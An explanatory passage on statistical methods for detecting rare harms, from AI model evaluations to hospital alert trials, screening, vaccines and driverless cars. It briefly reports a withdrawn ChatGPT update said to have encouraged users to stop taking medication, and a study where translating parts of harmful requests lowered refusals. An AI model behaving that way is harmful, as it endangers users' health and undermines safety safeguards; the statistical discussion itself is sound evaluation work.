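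A historical rate based on millions of turns avoids this problem but can still mislead, because the users, the grader or the way people report problems may have changed. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, tested such comparisons in vaccine monitoring. They took 93 medical outcomes that vaccines could not plausibly cause and compared their rates after vaccination with rates in the general population a year earlier. A good method would have flagged about 5% of the outcomes. The simplest version flagged between 30% and 100%, depending on the vaccine and the database. Adjusting for age and sex helped in some cases, but 12 of 13 adjusted analyses still flagged at least 40%.

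Li and colleagues then used these harmless outcomes to estimate the method's bias and correct for it. The correction brought false alarms down to about the intended rate, but the method missed more real effects. People who monitor AI systems could use the same idea by tracking something a new model cannot affect, such as the share of users' opening messages that a grader flags. If that share rises after a release along with the rate of harmful replies, the grader or the users have probably changed.

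A fair historical baseline can require several corrections, as comparisons of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers show. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews some of these comparisons. One covered 7.1 million miles and corrected the human crash rate for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. Without the last correction, human drivers would look safer than they are. In another comparison, the choice of baseline did not change the conclusion, as Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

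An earlier model is often a better baseline, because the evaluator can rerun it alongside the new one. Scoring criteria and graders should always be the same across models, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments. The guidance allows more flexibility in prompts and settings, since a prompt that suits one model may not bring out what another can do.

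Running both models on the same prompts can also make the test more sensitive. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. In the 10-versus-2 example, suppose both models answered the same 100,000 independent prompts, and the new model failed on both prompts that the old one failed on. Those two prompts do not distinguish the models, but only the new model failed on the other eight. The two-sided p-value for a split of 8 to 0 is about 0.008.

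When each model is compared only with its predecessor, small increases in harm can accumulate unnoticed. If five successive releases each raised the rate of a rare harm by 30%, the final rate would be 3.7 times the original, but no single comparison would be likely to detect a change. Keeping one old model as a fixed reference guards against this, provided it stays available. Replaying old conversations, as OpenAI did with Sol, keeps the old model's earlier replies, so the test cannot show where the new model would have led the conversation.

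A comparison group followed at the same time, such as patients whose clinicians lack the AI tool, helps account for changes over time. It works best when the tool is assigned at random. Even then, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, point out that small randomised groups can differ by chance, and that unequal dropout can unbalance groups that began alike. They also describe detection bias, where closer attention to one group uncovers more of its problems. An AI tool that prompts clinicians to record complications could therefore appear to cause them. Real harm could also be missed if clinicians without the tool pick up its advice from colleagues who have it, because the harm would then appear in both groups.

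### Recent guidance on statistics for AI evaluations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Arawjo mainly warns about automatic graders, because ordinary statistical tests on their raw scores produced too many false positives in simulations. For many measures of agreement between grader and humans, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", so using a well-validated grader does not remove it.

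Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people label a sample of the outputs and the evaluator uses their labels to estimate the grader's bias and correct the result. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. The method works well for common failures. But a random sample of even 1,000 turns from the 10-versus-2 test would probably contain none of the 12 harmful ones, so relabelling every flagged turn is a better use of reviewers' time.

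In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The paper distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a single score can conflate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the test might have included. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

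To check Sol's gore score, OpenAI could run its presumed 65 prompts hundreds of times and become almost certain which model does better on them. It would still be uncertain which model does better on the other requests for gore that users will send.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. When they tested this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than simpler methods did. But it requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

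A mixed model can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to separate NIST guidance on running benchmarks, researchers at Princeton University explain that this distinction is useful because developers can work on the tasks an AI agent always fails, but have no such target if it fails on different tasks each time.

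Little of this guidance was written for rare harms. The International Network's document leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way, and does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's examples are benchmarks that models fail fairly often. Twelve harmful turns in 200,000 would provide almost no information about which prompts are dangerous, so the estimates from a mixed model fitted to them would depend heavily on its assumptions. For counts that small, an exact test that keeps each conversation's turns together is easier to defend.

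## Allowing for the number of harms and groups examined

The exact test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.039 for 10 harmful turns from the new model against 2 from the old one, assuming the turns came from separate conversations. This p-value overstates the evidence if the evaluator picked this harm because it looked worst among 20 categories.

In any single category, the probability of an increase this extreme by chance is at most about 0.019. If nothing has changed and the categories are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 shows such an increase is at most 1 − (1 − 0.019)^20, or about 32%. The true figure is somewhat lower, because small counts allow few possible p-values. In a category with eight harmful turns, for example, only a split of 8 to 0 would be this extreme, which has a probability of 1 in 256. Still, an evaluator who tests 20 categories at every release will see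 results like this fairly often.

Testing many harms, groups or time points raises the chance that at least one shows an excess by luck, which statisticians call the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. With 20 categories, the cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the 10-versus-2 result misses it by a wide margin. With 12 harmful turns in total, only a split of 12 to 0 would pass. The correction works even when the categories are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

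### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Two other procedures flag more harms by taking the p-values in order. Suppose an evaluator tests five harms, and the 10-versus-2 result is harm D.

| Harm | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
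| E | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni flags only A. Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and divides 0.05 by the number of tests remaining, which is five for A, four for B and three for C. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, which is C's, so it flags A and B and never tests D. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, a chance of at most 5% of raising any false alarm, and it never flags fewer harms. The only reason to prefer Bonferroni is that it is easier to explain.

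The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the limit for each p-value at 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It flags the last harm in the list whose p-value meets its limit, and every harm above it. D passes, so the procedure flags A, B, C and D, although C misses its limit. The guarantee is weaker than Holm's. On average, no more than 5% of the harms it flags will be false alarms, as long as the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

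D passes here because three other harms had smaller p-values. If its p-value were the smallest of the 20, its limit would be 0.0025 under all three procedures, and it would fail all of them.

### Letting related harms support one another

These procedures don't account for what the harms have in common. If harassment, hate and threats all rise slightly in a new model, each rise makes the others more believable. A hierarchical Bayesian model can use this information. It assumes the changes are somewhat similar, estimates them together, and pulls each estimate towards the average. It pulls estimates based on few events the most.

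Suppose that the ratio of the new model's true rate to the old one's is usually close to 1, with about two-thirds of categories between 0.74 and 1.35. The observed ratio of 5 for 10 against 2 is so uncertain that a simple model gives it a weight of only about 13%. The estimated ratio falls to about 1.2, with a 77% probability that the harm has increased at all. If related harms had risen by half on average, the estimate would be about 1.8 and the probability about 98%. (These figures use a bell-curve approximation, which is rough with so few events.)

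In 2004 the statisticians Scott and Donald Berry published a model of this kind for side effects in drug trials. It has three levels: the individual side effects, the body systems they belong to, and the trial as a whole. A rise in one stomach complaint therefore counts for more if other stomach complaints rose too. The model also allows for the drug having no effect on a given complaint. An evaluator of AI models could group categories of harmful content in the same way.

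The drawback is that the result depends on how the analyst chooses the groups. The model also discounts a real harm that appears in only one category, because it looks just like a chance result.

### Whether to correct safety results at all

Some statisticians object to correcting safety data for multiple comparisons because tests for rare harms are already weak. Suppose the new model is five times as harmful, with true rates of 10 and 2 per 100,000 turns. A test with 100,000 turns per model would detect the difference about 56% of the time with a cutoff of 0.05, but only about 16% of the time with the corrected cutoff of 0.0025. With twice as many turns, the corrected test would detect it a little over half the time.

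Correction can also reward developers for testing harms that nobody worries about. Adding 80 such categories to the original 20 would lower the Bonferroni cutoff from 0.0025 to 0.0005, making a real increase in one of the original 20 even easier to dismiss. This could happen without bad faith, since long lists of harms are usually a sign of thorough testing.

The opposing argument is that uncorrected comparisons can produce many false alarms. A developer who compares 20 categories in ten languages for four versions of a model makes 800 comparisons. If nothing has changed, a cutoff of 0.05 could produce up to 40 false alarms, about half of them apparent increases in harm. Reviewers who investigate 20 false increases at every release will have less time for real ones and will probably start to assume that the next flag is false too.

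A sensible compromise is to use a lenient cutoff for screening and a stricter one for confirmation. With a screening cutoff of 0.1, the test in the example would detect the fivefold increase about 68% of the time. If nothing had changed, 20 categories would produce one false increase on average, which is manageable. The evaluator then retests only the flagged harms on fresh data (data not used to flag them) and corrects for the number of flags. With three flags, the Bonferroni cutoff for the retest is about 0.017, which is much easier to meet than 0.0025.

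This suits tests of AI models particularly well because a developer can often run another 100,000 prompts in a few days, whereas a trial with thousands of patients may take years to repeat.

### What AI safety researchers do

Recent AI safety papers differ on whether to correct for the number of comparisons, and the choice can change what they report. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals depend on which part of a harmful request is in a foreign language. They translated either the words that ask for something, such as "write a script", or the words that describe the harmful act. They gave 190 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, in Chinese and Spanish versions. In three of the four comparisons, the model refused about 5 percentage points less often when the harmful act was in the foreign language. The p-values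 were 0.013, 0.013 and 0.021, so each result would be significant by itself.

None of the three results passed Holm's procedure across the six tests that Zhou and colleagues had chosen in advance. A different test had the smallest p-value and passed, but the next smallest, 0.013, was above its limit of 0.01 (0.05/5). All three also failed Holm's procedure across all 46 tests. Under Benjamini–Hochberg on the same 46, the two Spanish results passed and the Chinese one narrowly failed. With a second automatic grader, the Spanish results also passed Holm's procedure across the six tests.

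The estimated gaps stayed between 4.8 and 5.9 points throughout. The verdict doesn't change in this way when the effect is large enough. For Mistral Small 4, which the researchers added later, the Spanish gap was 13.7 points, and its p-value was about 0.00001 after correction for 12 tests.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied when AI agents fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. In one experiment, they removed a particular pattern from the internal activations of seven models and compared the effect with removing a random pattern. Four models fetched pages more often, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The paper states that they did not correct for the number of models tested.

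If the pattern made no difference and the seven results were independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one such interval, but only about a one in 5,000 chance of four or more. The lack of correction therefore does little to weaken the finding that some models respond. It matters more for Llama-3.1-8B, whose increase of 2.0 points (interval 0.5 to 3.7) would probably miss a Bonferroni cutoff for seven tests. The other three increases, of 7.0 to 9.5 points, would easily meet it.

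### Comparisons that nobody counted

A correction for multiple comparisons depends on an accurate count of the comparisons made, and published counts often leave some out. A developer may test ten checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) with three wordings of the instructions and two graders, which gives 60 versions of every comparison. If the developer reports only one version, readers cannot tell whether it was chosen in advance or picked because its result was convenient.

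The cutoff for counting a reply as harmful is one such choice. Nawal and colleagues had a grader score replies from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. Among replies that followed a fetched page, this cutoff counted 68.7% of Granite-3.1-8B's as harmful and 60.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's, a gap of about 9 points. With a cutoff of 4, the figures were 58.8% and 24.0%, a gap of about 35 points. The researchers reported both cutoffs, but reporting only one could make the two models look similar or very different.

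Choices inside an experiment can matter just as much. To remove their pattern, Nawal and colleagues first had to estimate it and decide which layer of the network to take it from. When they did both using the requests on which they also measured the effect, page fetching rose by 12.8 to 50.7 points in five models. When they measured the effect on separate requests, page fetching rose by only 2.0 to 9.5 points in four models. Choosing and measuring on the same data probably explains part of the difference, although the two analyses may also have used different layers. The researchers treated the larger figures as descriptive only.

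Examining subgroups also quickly increases the number of comparisons. An evaluator who finds no overall increase in harm may look separately at new users, teenagers, long conversations and each language. Some of these groups deserve attention, which is a reason to name them before seeing the results.

If the evaluator has kept a record of every comparison, a permutation test can allow for all of them at once. The evaluator shuffles the model labels among the conversations, so that any remaining difference is due to chance, then repeats every comparison and notes the smallest p-value. After several thousand shuffles, the corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as small as the smallest one in the real data. Related categories stay related in the shuffled data, so this correction is usually less strict than Bonferroni. Shuffling whole conversations also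 keeps turns from the same conversation together.

### Looking repeatedly as data arrive

Monitoring also creates multiple comparisons, because each new look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. An evaluator who uses a cutoff of 0.05 at each of five evenly spaced looks has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. With ten looks the chance is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

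Clinical trials usually allow for repeated checks of the data by planning a few of them and setting a stricter cutoff for each. That is awkward for a service in constant use, where a monitoring team may want to check the count every morning. Sequential tests that allow any number of checks are more suitable.

One such test uses a running score that starts at 1. The evaluator chooses in advance an increase worth detecting, such as a doubling. If the new model produces harmful turns at twice the old model's rate and both handle equal traffic, each harmful turn has a 2/3 chance of coming from the new model, compared with 1/2 if the rates are equal. Each harmful turn from the new model therefore multiplies the score by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and each one from the old model multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. If the models are equally harmful, the average multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality,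 the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks it.

For 10 harmful turns against 2, the score is (4/3)^10 × (2/3)^2, or about 7.9. The new model would have to produce four more harmful turns in a row for the score to pass 20. If the evaluator had happened to choose a fivefold increase, which fits these data best, the score would still be only about 18. The same counts gave a p-value of 0.039 in a single planned test, so the freedom to look at any time noticeably reduces power. For 20 categories, a Bonferroni correction would raise the required score from 20 to 400.

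A test like this would suit the reporting system proposed in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025). People affected by a particular AI system could report bad experiences to an organisation that pools the reports and acts when a pattern emerges. The paper's example is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, about a week after users began complaining online that, among other things, it encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Those complaints were numerous enough for OpenAI to notice, but Dai and colleagues worry about problems that never attract that much attention.

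One of their examples is an activist group that collects reports from people turned down by a bank's loan algorithm. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of applicants. If the algorithm treats everyone equally and everyone is equally likely to report a problem, about 10% of reports should come from that minority. To test for a doubling to 20%, the activists would multiply the score by 2 for each report from the minority and by 8/9 for every other report. If seven of the first 20 reports came from the minority, the score would be about 28, enough to justify an investigation. But if the activists were watching ten groups, the score would have to reach 200, which would require ten of the first 20 reports to come from the minority.

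The group may just be more willing to report, so an alarm is a reason to collect better data, such as the bank's records of who applied and who got a loan.

### More deaths in two hospitals

Subgroups and repeated looks at the data both complicated a trial of hospital software that Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) reported in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. The software applied a fixed rule to blood tests to identify patients whose kidneys were suddenly failing. At six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, the researchers randomly assigned 6,030 such patients to usual care or to a pop-up alert that appeared when a clinician opened their record.

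The alerts made no difference overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of those in usual care had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. In both groups, 8.9% died. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without them (8.6%). The risk of death there was 1.82 times as high with alerts, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.72 and a p-value of 0.003. At the four teaching hospitals, the risk was 0.89 times as high with alerts, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.06.

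Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups, and one of them will always look worst. Without any grouping, a test of whether the effect on deaths varied among the six hospitals gave a p-value of 0.05. The teaching split gave 0.001. Multiplying 0.001 by 31 gives about 0.03, and multiplying again by four, for the combined outcome and its three parts, gives about 0.12. This overcorrects, because the splits and outcomes overlap, but 0.001 certainly overstates the evidence.

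Other evidence makes chance a less likely explanation. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients at the non-teaching hospitals had died within 14 days. The usual-care group had the same death rate, so the excess did not come from an unusually low rate in that group. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk to 1.58, but the interval still excluded 1.

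The trial's safety board could not have spotted the problem from the analyses it received. It reviewed the data four times, and the guidelines made it easier to stop for harm (a p-value of 0.005 or less) than for benefit (0.001 or less). But every analysis pooled the six hospitals, so lower death rates at the teaching hospitals hid the excess.

Wilson and colleagues called the result "hypothesis generating" and said it was too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. But they also wrote in the same paper that the assumption of minimal risk had "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Their advice against using such alerts is easier to defend, because the alerts had shown no benefit that could outweigh a possible harm.

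### What later kidney trials found

The obvious next step was to test alerts again in the non-teaching hospitals. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, planned to do so with a new alert that named drugs the patient might need to stop taking. They intended to analyse the non-teaching hospitals separately halfway through recruitment there. The first interim analysis, at the teaching hospitals, found no sign of harm, but the ethics board still refused to let the trial expand. All 5,060 patients came from four teaching hospitals, where 10.0% died with alerts and 11.2% without. This relative risk of 0.90 was almost the same as at the teaching hospitals in 2021. The board's decision may have protected patients from a real danger, but it also prevented the trial from testing the signal where it had arisen.

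The 2023 trial also had a favourable subgroup result. Among patients taking a common type of stomach-acid drug, those in the alert group did better, with a p-value of 0.02. That was one of three drug groups, so the result would miss the Bonferroni cutoff of about 0.017. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that the difference could be due to chance.

An even earlier signal seems not to have recurred. A 2015 kidney-alert trial found more dialysis among surgical patients, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, which reports a more recent trial in China. In the 2021 trial, Wilson and colleagues found that the alerts had a broadly similar effect on the combined outcome in medical and surgical patients. When successive trials find harm in different subgroups and none overall, chance becomes a more plausible explanation for each finding.

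Trials of more active help were also disappointing. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* describes a trial in which a team of specialists sent advice about each patient. Among 4,003 patients, 19.8% of those in the advice group got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 18.4% in usual care. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning risk score to decide which patients should see a kidney specialist early, and found no benefit among 180 patients. Eight patients in the early-consultation group and six in usual care died in hospital, far too few deaths to show whether the approach was safe.

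Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. The relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96 (interval 0.89 to 1.03). This is reassuring about alerts in general, but an average across many hospitals is weak evidence about two particular ones. Chen and colleagues also wrote that the 2021 researchers considered the harm at the non-teaching hospitals a true effect, which is more definite than the original paper's wording.

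Combining studies as they accumulate is another way of looking at data repeatedly, and Chen and colleagues allowed for this with trial sequential analysis. Alerts appeared to reduce the risk of worsening kidney injury by 9%, which was significant by the ordinary standard, but under the stricter standard of the sequential analysis it was too early to draw that conclusion. A 16% increase in dialysis did meet the stricter standard. The researchers rated this evidence as very low certainty, and suggested that patients may have received more dialysis because the alerts led to more consultations with kidney specialists.

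## Counting one kind of harm or all harms together

In the kidney-alert studies that Chen and colleagues combined, patients whose clinicians got alerts received more dialysis but did not die more often. An evaluator who counted only deaths would have missed this possible harm. Most follow-ups involve a similar choice about which harms to count. A cause-specific measure counts one kind of harm, such as deaths from one disease or outputs in one category. An all-cause measure counts every harm of a given severity, such as all deaths or all severe outputs, whatever their kind or presumed cause.

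Whether researchers count one kind of harm or all harms together can determine whether they detect an excess. Suppose they test an AI tool on 50,000 patients and compare them with 50,000 others. If the tool had no effect, 1,000 patients would die in each group, 30 of them from strokes. If the tool doubles stroke deaths and changes nothing else, the researchers would see 60 stroke deaths against 30 (p ≈ 0.002), but 1,030 total deaths against 1,000 (p ≈ 0.5).

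### Why a total can hide a real harm

Both comparisons include the same 30 extra deaths, but the total varies much more by chance because it also includes 970 other deaths in each arm, which add noise but no information about strokes. The difference between two independent counts typically varies by about the square root of their sum. For stroke deaths, that is √90, or about 9.5, so an excess of 30 is more than three times the typical variation. For all deaths, it is √2,030, or about 45, so chance often produces an excess of 30.

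With a cutoff of 0.05, a trial of this size would detect the doubling nearly nine times in ten by counting stroke deaths, but only about one time in ten by counting all deaths. The researchers would need almost 900,000 patients in each arm to have 80% power when counting all deaths.

The total also provides little reassurance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% fewer deaths to 12% more, and the upper end would mean about 120 extra deaths, four times the true excess. Reporting that "overall mortality did not differ significantly" would be accurate but very misleading. Leaving out deaths that the tool could hardly have caused doesn't help much. If 100 patients in each arm died in accidents, removing them would leave 930 deaths against 900, and the p-value would still be about 0.5.

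### What a total can catch

Totals are better for detecting a harm that is spread across many causes. If the tool made clinicians slightly slower to respond to every emergency, deaths from each cause might rise by 10%. The increase would be clear in total deaths but in few of the individual causes.

| What the tool does | Stroke deaths | p-value | All deaths | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles stroke deaths | 60 against 30 | 0.002 | 1,030 against 1,000 | 0.5 |
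| Raises deaths from every cause by 10% | 33 against 30 | 0.8 | 1,100 against 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Leads doctors to record 30 other deaths as strokes | 60 against 30 | 0.002 | 1,000 against 1,000 | 1 |

A total can also include harms that nobody foresaw. Researchers who worry that a tool will miss strokes may count only strokes, when the tool's real fault is recommending dangerous doses of a heart drug. The deaths caused by those doses are in the total even if no one thought to look for them.

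The third advantage of a total is that it requires no judgement about cause. In the last row of the table, the tool helps doctors complete death certificates, so they now write "stroke" where they used to write "unknown", but no more people have died. Blinded labelling might not reveal this change in recording if the records differ between the arms.

However, equal totals don't show that deaths were relabelled, because a total this noisy could easily look equal even if 30 more people had died. Checking the categories that the deaths would have come from is more useful. If 100 deaths in the comparison arm had an unknown cause and only 70 did in the arm with the tool, relabelling becomes much more plausible.

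### The dispute over cancer screening

Cancer researchers have long disagreed about whether to count only deaths from the cancer being screened for or deaths from all causes, even though their trials have included more than a million people. In a 2023 meta-analysis of the lifetime gained from screening, Bretthauer and colleagues claimed that cancer screening does not save lives, except possibly when doctors examine the lower bowel with a flexible camera. But screening reduces deaths from the cancers it looks for. If it doesn't extend life, it must be causing other deaths that cancel out the benefit.

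Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, counted deaths from causes other than the targeted cancer in 17 screening trials with about 1.3 million participants. These deaths were 0.2% more common with screening. The 95% interval ran from 0.5% fewer to 0.9% more, which excludes an increase of more than 1%.

Lei and colleagues argue that researchers should report target and off-target deaths separately, because adding them together mixes two very different outcomes. In the trials' comparison groups, the targeted cancer caused between 2.3% of deaths (in a prostate trial) and 33.1% (in a lung trial). The ASCO Post's *Noncancer-Related Mortality in RCTs With Targeted Screening* gives the lower figure as 2.6%, which is the lowest share among the bowel trials. When that share is small, even a large reduction in deaths from the targeted cancer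 barely changes total deaths. Bowel cancer caused about 3.5% of deaths in the bowel trials, so preventing a fifth of bowel cancer deaths would reduce all deaths by only 0.7%.

The argument for counting all deaths together is that people care much more about whether they die than about which cause is recorded. Separate counts also depend on doctors assigning causes correctly. Suppose screening finds a man's cancer and he dies of a heart attack after surgery. If his doctor records heart disease, screening appears to have prevented a cancer death. Lei and colleagues reply that this kind of error also adds a death to the off-target count, so researchers who look at both counts may notice it.

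The paper's separate counts are more informative than a total, but they leave more doubt about whether screening saves lives than the paper suggests. Its upper limit for the rise in off-target deaths, 0.9%, comes from pooling every kind of screening. A rise that large would outweigh a 0.7% benefit from bowel screening. Lung screening has a larger possible benefit, about 5% of all deaths, but the three lung trials alone had 945 off-target deaths with screening and 896 without. That is an increase of about 5%, with an interval from about 4% fewer to 15% more, which includes both no harm and enough harm to cancel the benefit.

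Counting all harms together is no more reliable, because the total can hide a small effect. A 2026 review, *Effectiveness and Safety of Colorectal Cancer Screening Via Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, combined five trials with almost 1.5 million participants and found a relative risk of death from any cause of 1.0, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. It concluded that there was no evidence of a reduction in deaths, but the interval is also consistent with a true reduction of 0.7%.

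### How a vaccine programme used both measures

The malaria vaccine RTS,S shows how researchers can choose a measure to suit each signal. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* (Guerra Mendoza, Garric and colleagues, 2019) reported results for three groups of nearly 3,000 children each. There were 11 cases of meningitis among children who received four doses, 10 among those who received three, and one in the control group. Cerebral malaria, a severe form that causes coma, occurred in 19, 24 and 10 children in the same groups. Among girls of all ages in the trial, 2.4% of those who received the vaccine died of any cause, compared with 1.3% of those who did not.

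But fewer of the vaccinated children had at least one serious medical event of any kind, between 24% and 25% compared with 28% of the control group. Guerra Mendoza and colleagues thought the meningitis and cerebral malaria results were probably due to chance, but serious enough to investigate further. Klein, Shann and colleagues, who took the deaths more seriously, had already objected in *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls* (2016) that the vaccine prevented malaria without reducing overall mortality.

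A pilot programme then introduced the vaccine in randomly chosen areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, and compared them with areas that would receive it later. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how 18 hospitals tested children for meningitis and cerebral malaria using standard definitions. Among girls, researchers counted deaths from all causes except injury. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* (Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues, 2026) explains that many children died at home, and that interviews with relatives could not reliably identify deaths from malaria or meningitis.

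Only some children in the pilot areas received the vaccine, so any harm would look smaller than in the original trial. The same happens in an AI trial when only some clinicians open the tool. Milligan and Fogelson (2024), in *Statistical report, RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine Pilot Evaluation (MVPE)*, calculated the ratios they would expect if each signal were real, and compared them with the results after 46 months.

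| Measure | Ratio in the original trial | Expected in the pilot if real | Observed in the pilot (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 10.5 | 4.1 | 0.98 (0.63 to 1.5) |
| Cerebral malaria | 2.15 | 1.6 | 0.94 (0.63 to 1.4) |
| Effect on deaths in girls relative to boys | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.15) |

The results for meningitis and girls' deaths were inconsistent with the original signals. The result for cerebral malaria was reassuring but could not exclude the signal (p = 0.06), partly because the original estimate was so uncertain.

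The researchers also used all-cause mortality to answer the objection about overall deaths. Among children old enough to have had three doses, deaths from all causes except injury were 13% lower in the vaccine areas, with an interval from about 3% to 22%. This comparison could detect a difference because malaria causes a large share of young children's deaths in these areas and the researchers had about 12,000 deaths to compare. Few AI trials will study a harm that makes up such a large share of the total or have that many events to compare.

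### Any crash, or only crashes that are the car's fault

For driverless cars, the closest equivalent to a cause-specific measure is the number of crashes that were the car's fault. Waymo publishes an all-cause measure instead, counting crashes regardless of who caused them. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 180 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the 1,020 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

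A measure based on fault would probably make Waymo look even better. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of the company's most serious crashes in 2025. In the one it considered most clearly Waymo's fault, a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a mistake by the driving software.

But a fair comparison must apply the same standard of fault to human drivers. Suppose investigators blamed Waymo for a tenth of its 180 injury crashes, and human drivers for half of their 1,020. Waymo would then have 18 at-fault crashes to the human drivers' 510, or about 96% fewer. Comparing Waymo's 18 with all 1,020 would give 98%, but that would hold the human drivers responsible for crashes that other people caused.

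Counting only crashes that were the car's fault can also miss harm that the car causes indirectly. If a software update makes a car brake abruptly when nothing is in the way, drivers behind may run into it, and the police will usually blame them. The fault-based count stays the same while more people get hurt. A count of all crashes includes these collisions, but a separate count of rear-end collisions would show the increase sooner.

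Waymo publishes counts by type of crash, using a classification like the one in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. These front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals don't separate crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind from those in which the Waymo hit the other vehicle, so they don't show how many of the remaining crashes Waymo could prevent.

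Even in its all-crash measure, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police data on human drivers work the same way. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits another car, neither measure includes the injury. The rule makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, but anyone investigating a signal about blocked roads would need other data.

These figures provide little evidence about deaths. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and reports 95% fewer such crashes, or about 3 compared with an expected 58. That is strong evidence about the combined outcome, but serious injuries far outnumber deaths, so deaths alone could follow a different pattern. As a rough illustration, suppose human drivers would have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's distance, human drivers would have an average of 2.7 fatal crashes, and a driver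 no safer than average would have none about 7% of the time. Even a record of no fatal crashes would therefore be only modest evidence of fewer deaths. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), which further limits the evidence.

### An overall result that isn't a total

In a trial of whether AI helps people acquire dangerous skills, a participant's success counts as the harmful event. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Their main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks. With AI, 5.2% did so (4 of 77), compared with 6.6% without it (5 of 76).

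This is an overall result, but a person who completes two of the three tasks adds nothing to it, whereas any death adds to total mortality. Both measures are insensitive, total mortality because it includes so many unrelated events and the trial's main measure because it includes so few events of any kind. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but saw nine successes in total.

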